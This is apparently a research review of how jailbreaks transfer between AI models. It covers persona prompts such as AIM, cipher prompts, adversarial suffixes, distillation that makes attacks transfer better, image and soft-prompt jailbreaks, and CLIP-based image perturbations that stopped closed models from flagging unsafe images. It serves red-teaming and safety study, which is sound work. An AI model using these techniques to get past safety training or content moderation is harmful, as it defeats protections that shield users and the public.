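The 33 jailbreak methods include persona prompts and cipher prompts. Persona prompts keep the request in ordinary language but surround it with a role or a justification. A well-known one, AIM, asks the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story about Machiavelli. Others cite an expert or claim an educational purpose. Cipher prompts disguise the request, for example by removing the vowels or replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet.

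Persona prompts transferred far more often than ciphers. Angell and colleagues argue that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, whereas ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

However, Angell reports that persona prompts were also the most successful attacks overall, and this alone would make them transfer more. If a type of prompt works half the time on every model, it will transfer half the time even between models with unrelated weaknesses, while a type that works 5% of the time will transfer only 5% of the time. A fair comparison would measure how much more often a prompt works on the target when it has already worked on the source.

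Ciphers can also fail because the target model cannot read them. Angell gave the example of a request, written without vowels, for software to take over someone's computer. The model interpreted it as a request to control another computer and explained an ordinary tool for remote login. This failure reflects the model's limited reading ability and is little evidence of how it represents harmful requests.

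Persona prompts do not transfer to every model either. The persona prompt AIM worked extremely well on only three to six of the 20 models, and no other jailbreak's effectiveness differed so much between models.

In an earlier study, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) found a similar contrast between natural-language prompts and adversarial suffixes. They used one language model to rewrite harmful requests until another complied. Prompts found on Vicuna transferred better than suffixes to every model except GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues thought that prompts with a clear meaning target weaknesses that models share because they learn from similar data. The advantage of persona prompts is therefore consistent with either shared data or shared representations. The GPT-3.5 exception may be due to Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations,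 but one exception is weak evidence for this.

Different jailbreaks may also work in different ways. Angell thinks that suffixes mainly suppress the refusal direction, while persona prompts create a conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. Ball and colleagues, however, found signs that different types of jailbreak share a mechanism. If Angell is right, a single similarity score for each pair of models may predict transfer much better for some jailbreaks than for others.

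### Making a source more like its target

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained the source model (the student) to imitate the target model (the teacher). The student trained for one pass on the teacher's answers to the 52,000 harmless instructions in Alpaca. The training data also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests, because fine-tuning on harmless answers alone tends to weaken a model's safety training. The data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

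| Teacher (target) | Student (source) | Increase in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.10 to 0.12 |

The Gemma teacher and its student went from sharing about 44 in 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. The researchers measured similarity on prompts that were also in the training data, so the gain on new prompts could be smaller. Distillation between two Llama models barely changed their similarity, perhaps because they had already learned from the same data.

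The researchers then tested transfer with the original 10,329 prompts. They selected the prompts whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold and averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose during training for all three pairs and at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The gains were modest for the smaller models and larger for the pair with the Gemma teacher.

Neither the prompts nor the teacher changed during this test, so the average could rise only because a different set of prompts passed the threshold. Suppose four prompts have success scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the teacher. Before distillation, the first three are strong on the student, and their average success on the teacher is 0.6. If the third is no longer strong on the student after distillation, the average rises to 0.8.

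Qwen-2.5 7B originally complied with most prompts that used the AIM jailbreak, while Llama-3.1 8B usually refused them. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen resisted AIM much better. A jailbreak that worked on Qwen was then more likely to work on Llama too, as the hypothesis predicts. But any training that makes a student model harder to jailbreak could have a similar effect, because the prompts that still work on it would tend to be those that work on most models.

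A second test partly avoids this problem by using new attacks. Angell and colleagues searched for adversarial suffixes on each student before and after distillation. Suffixes from the distilled students transferred better to the teacher in all three pairs and at every threshold. The improvement was marginal for the smallest models, but Angell put the relative gain at nearly 50% for a larger pair and higher for the largest.

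This is better evidence that distillation helps an attacker. Meade and colleagues saw little such transfer, but their teacher resisted suffixes from every source.

### What else distillation changes

The 2025 version of the paper states that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer, while the 2026 abstract states that raising similarity through distillation "systematically increases" transfer. The newer wording fits the evidence better, because distillation also changes a model's answers and style, which could affect transfer too.

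The timing gives some reason to doubt that similarity is the main cause of transfer. The neighbour score rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

Style could influence both measurements. The neighbour score uses activations from just before a model starts its reply, which may partly reflect how the reply will begin. A student that has learned to open its replies as the teacher does could therefore gain shared neighbours. Style may also have helped the suffixes. For each request, the researchers removed the refusal direction from the distilled student to obtain a harmful answer, then searched for a suffix that would make the student produce that answer. After distillation, the answer probably resembled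 the teacher's own writing, and a suffix may more easily elicit a reply that matches the teacher's natural phrasing.

Fine-tuning itself could also be responsible. The students trained on thousands of refusals, which may have made them more resistant to AIM regardless of what they learned from the teacher. But in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, and the models became less safe. When a listener asked whether Qwen's resistance to AIM came from the teacher or just from further training, Angell replied that there wasn't enough evidence to tell.

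Training a second student on a different teacher's answers would help settle this. For example, one copy of Qwen-2.5 14B could learn from Gemma-2 27B and another from a Llama model, with the same prompts, refusals and amount of training. Researchers would then test attacks from both copies on Gemma. If the two sets of attacks transferred equally well, further training would be the likely cause. If attacks from the copy taught by Gemma transferred better, the cause would be something that copy had learned from Gemma, which could be either style or representations.

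Separating the effect of similar activations from that of similar answers requires changing each independently, much as Wiedeman and Wang did with their penalty on image classifiers. One student would learn Gemma's answers while a loss term kept its nearest neighbours as they were before training. Another would keep its own answers while a loss term pulled its neighbours towards Gemma's. If similar representations cause transfer, attacks from the second student should transfer better than attacks from the first. Researchers would have to check that both students refuse equally often, since Wertheizer and colleagues' attempt to push two models' activations apart also changed how readily the model refused. They should also measure similarity on prompts that neither student saw in training.

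## Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open models that accept both images and text, and found that image jailbreaks made on one model showed almost no transfer to others. Transfer might have been expected, because adversarial images often transfer between classifiers and text suffixes transfer between some language models.

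### How a vision-language model reads an image

The models in the study have three parts. An image encoder turns each small patch of the image into a list of numbers. A connector, usually a small network, converts these lists into vectors like those the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the user's text and generates a reply.

Developers usually start from a pretrained encoder and a pretrained language model. A common encoder is CLIP, which was trained to match images with text. Developers then train the connector, and usually the language model too, on tasks that involve images. Two vision-language models can therefore have the same encoder and start from the same language model but differ in their connectors.

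### One image for many requests

Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images to make a model give harmful and useful answers to a range of harmful requests. They set no limit on what the images could look like. They used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how harmful and useful the answers were, shown here on a scale from 0% to 100%.

They first attacked 30 models one at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was made on within 500 optimisation steps, but had little or no effect on any other, even those that shared an encoder or a language model with the first. They then made one image for each of three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. By contrast, Liu and colleagues had greatly improved transfer between image classifiers by attacking several networks at once.

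Niu and others had reported image jailbreaks that did transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Niu's paper counted any reply, even nonsense, as a success if it lacked a typical refusal phrase, and did not report how often the models complied without the image. When Schaeffer's group gave one of the paper's example requests to the same target model without an image, the reply was almost identical to the one reported with the image.

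They suggest that their images failed to transfer because there are so many possible images to choose from. By their rough count, there are about 10^2,000,000 possible images, compared with at most 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. With so many options, a search can find an image that exploits the quirks of eight models without relying on anything they share. This would explain why eight models were as easy to attack as one. But the number of options cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks that change each color value in a 224 × 224 photograph by up to 16 often transfer between classifiers, even though they have more than 10^200,000 options.

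### Almost identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer between models that were nearly the same. Four models started with identical encoders, language models and connectors, and three of them were then trained on additional data. With a jailbreak image made using the first model, that model scored about 87.5%, and the scores of the other three rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

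Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data still partly worked on slightly later versions of that model. On the version trained for three passes, the score was about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack.

In the most informative failure, an image made on one model did not work on a second model that had started out identical but was trained differently. The first model's connector and language model were trained together from the start, while the second model's connector was trained alone first. The second connector therefore began joint training from a different starting point, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that how image information enters the language model is critical for transfer.

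Finally, they attacked groups of models closely related to a target. Transfer improved as the group grew from one model to two to eight, and with eight it was nearly complete for every target except the one with the separately trained connector. These related models shared their starting weights, so the result is evidence about shared origins more than about features that models learn independently.

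### Models that turn images into tokens

Some models have no connector. They convert images into tokens and train on images and text together from the beginning. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked one of these, Chameleon-7B. Their best images made it comply with 72.5% of 80 new requests, compared with 2.5% without an attack. The same images never worked on the larger Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, which has a connector, the images raised compliance from 8.8% to 10%, a difference of one request. The best text suffix raised it to 41.3%, though another suffix did not raise it.

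The 72.5% overstates how well these images worked on the model they were made for. Converting an image into tokens blocks the gradient, so Rando and colleagues used a smooth approximation of that step. In a separate test with one image per request, images made with this approximation stopped working entirely when the model used its normal conversion. Images made with a second approximation still worked 47.5% of the time. These images did not transfer to other models either, which is better evidence because they did work on their own source.

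### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues explain these failures by distinguishing attacks on the input from attacks on activations. Input attacks can transfer because models trained on similar data compute similar functions, but activation attacks also require the models to have similar geometry.

Their mathematical argument uses the pair of networks described earlier, which compute the same function with different activations. The first turns an input x into activations φ(x) and reads its output from them with weights w:

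f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second transforms the activations with an invertible matrix and adjusts its weights to compensate:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀw

Q cancels out, so every attack on the input that works on one network also works on the other, as with the rotated toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues. If an attacker instead adds a vector δ to the activations, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which can be quite different.

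For example, suppose the first network has activations (2, 1) and outputs the first number, 2. The attack (−3, 0) lowers the output to −1. The second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 2), and outputs the second. The same attack changes its activations to (−2, 2), so its output is still 2.

If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the share of the attack's effect that carries over is

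R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

for the strongest attack of a given length. This is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. With H activations, R has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/H. The chance that it is at least t in either direction is at most 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). For H = 4,096, a common size in language models, R is typically about 0.016, and the chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over is below 3 in a billion. In half of all cases, the attack pushes the second network the wrong way.

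These two networks have the same features up to a rotation, yet almost no attack on the activations of one works on the other.

Gupta and colleagues then argue that images act more like attacks on activations, because a vision-language model's real input is text and an image is a disturbance inside the language model. But an image is also an input to the whole model, which weakens their argument. If two vision-language models computed the same function of images and text, the proof would apply to images too, and every image jailbreak would transfer. The failures to transfer therefore mean that the models respond differently to these images. Gupta and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that the connector causes this difference.

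### Testing the explanation

The first experiment used ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds and each classified about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The researchers looked for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images from one class as another class. Perturbations of the input worked about as well on other networks as on the source network, or slightly less well. Perturbations of hidden activations worked on the source network but rarely on others, even when the researchers computed them on up to seven networks at once. The exceptions came from the first layer, where the networks may have diverged least.

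The language-model experiment used soft prompts, which are vectors fed directly into the model in place of words. A jailbreak made of 80 such vectors was optimised on each of eight models, then tested on other models that use vectors of the same length. The soft prompts hardly ever made the other models' replies more harmful. However, their success on the model they were optimised on varied greatly between runs.

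The researchers then fine-tuned one small Llama 3 model on three data sets and saved copies during training, which gave 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, often with no loss of success. The researchers compared the models' activations on 100 texts, using CKA and the average cosine similarity between two models' activations for the same text.

| Models compared | Average cosine | CKA | Transfer of soft prompts |
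|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Consistent, often complete |
| Independently developed models | Below 0.05 | From about 0.4 to 0.99 | Hardly any |

The cosine compares activations in each model's own coordinates, whereas CKA ignores rotations. Some independent pairs had a CKA as high as 0.99 although their cosine was close to zero. We would expect this if the models arranged texts similarly but in different coordinates. It does not prove that their features match, since a few strong directions can dominate CKA. The fine-tuned models also share most of their weights, so attacks could transfer between them because of effects of their common lineage other than similar coordinates. A more direct test would be to estimate the rotation between two independent models from ordinary texts, apply it to an attack, and check whether the attack then transfers.

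The third experiment tested text suffixes on 16 vision-language models that received no image. Suffixes made using two of the models worked on between 0% and 100% of requests on the others. They seemed to transfer better to models with the same language model, while the image encoder made little difference. Vision-language models can therefore share text jailbreaks, as ordinary language models do, but this is little evidence about whether image jailbreaks transfer.

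In the last experiment, the researchers bypassed the connector by optimising the vectors it passes to the language model instead of the image itself. These attacks did transfer to other vision-language models. This suggests that the language models respond similarly to the same vectors, and that the connectors prevent transfer by turning the same image into different vectors. The failed transfer between the two models with differently trained connectors is consistent with this explanation.

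The paper's abstract attributes this transfer to similar geometry just after the connector, but the paper found no pair of models with similar activations there. Activations became similar only by the language model's final layer, and only in models built on the same language model. Transfer therefore does not seem to require similarity at the point of attack. It may be enough that the language models process the inserted vectors in similar ways, which is likely when they have a common origin.

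### Images that change what closed models describe

Other researchers have made images that transfer widely, but their goal is to make a model describe a slightly altered photograph as a different scene. Roughly, they adjust the pixels until several CLIP encoders represent the photograph much like a chosen second image. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, report success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. They propose that vision-language models share certain semantic features, and they use several encoders to capture those features.

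*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer method on 24 models, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale. A judge model compared the target's description of the altered photograph with its description of the second image, and a similarity above 0.5 counted as a success. The success rate averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models and 81.7% on the other 14. The rate was 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. With the limit halved to 8, the average was 47.7% on six commercial models.

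These results show that the closed models share sensitivities with CLIP, but some of the open targets are not independent of CLIP. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder and BLIP-2 a related one, while Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL use other designs. Nie and colleagues had their highest success rate, 95.5%, on LLaVA. For closed models, outsiders cannot tell whether the encoder was derived from CLIP, was trained on similar image-caption pairs, or represents images similarly for another reason.

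Some of the transfer seems specific to CLIP. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of altered images that make AI agents ignore price limits, reports a preliminary test on four encoders. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP, 52% on the related EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. Combining source models also helped, unlike in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments. Attacks made on either of two open vision-language models alone worked on GPT-4o 13% and 16% of the time, while attacks made on both together worked 41% of the time. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) likewise reports that its method's improvement depends on using three CLIP encoders rather than one.

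Nie and colleagues also compared encoders directly, using CKA on 1,000 captioned images. Some late layers of a CLIP encoder were more similar to late layers of a target's encoder than the two final layers were to each other. An attack that used several late layers transferred better than earlier attacks that used only the last. This is only suggestive evidence that similarity causes the transfer, because the comparison covered two CLIP encoders and two open targets, and the new attack differed from earlier ones in other ways.

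### Changing what a model sees and overriding its refusal

An adversarial image that changes a model's description only has to change the encoder's output. If the encoder represents a street as a market, the connector and language model process that content as usual. Each model's connector has learned to translate its own encoder's output, so the same false content can reach the language model even when the encoders and connectors differ between models.

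A jailbreak image must make the language model answer requests that it would otherwise refuse, whatever the image shows. Ordinary training does not teach different models' connectors a common way to translate this effect, so the vectors that produce it in one model may have no particular meaning after passing through another model's connector. This would explain both sets of results, but nobody has yet tested it directly.

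Description attacks can still cause harm despite their different aim. Nie and colleagues altered unsafe images and asked models to check them for prohibited content. The alterations reduced the share of unsafe images detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models still applied their safety rules, but they misread the images, describing a violent scene, for example, as people walking near a wall.

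The studies differ in more than their aims. Schaeffer and colleagues needed one image to work for many requests, while Nie and colleagues made a new image for each pair of photographs. The jailbreaks were made by optimising a whole model's reply, and most of the description attacks by matching an encoder's output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial images transfer between vision-language models and say it is unclear which differences matter most. A fairer comparison would use the same models and search method for both aims.

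### How much a failed search can show

An attack may fail to transfer because the method used to find it was poor, even if the models share weaknesses. Nie and colleagues compared three methods that used the same three CLIP encoders and the same pixel limit. Their average success rates on the same ten commercial models were 36.2%, 44.0% and 77.1%, so the first two methods missed shared weaknesses that the third found. Another method, which used only one encoder, succeeded just 0.6% of the time. Someone who had tried only that method might have concluded that the models had nothing in common with CLIP.

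Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open whether transferable image jailbreaks exist. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) later reported an image that raised average compliance on three small closed models from 20% to 32%.

The original failures are still informative because the same search found images that transferred between closely related models, so it could detect some kinds of shared weakness. Those shared weaknesses disappeared after modest further training or a change in how the connector was trained. This is good evidence that these particular images exploited details of individual models, but weak evidence about whether the models share features. The two networks in Gupta and colleagues' proof share all their features up to a rotation and would still fail a transfer test on their activations.
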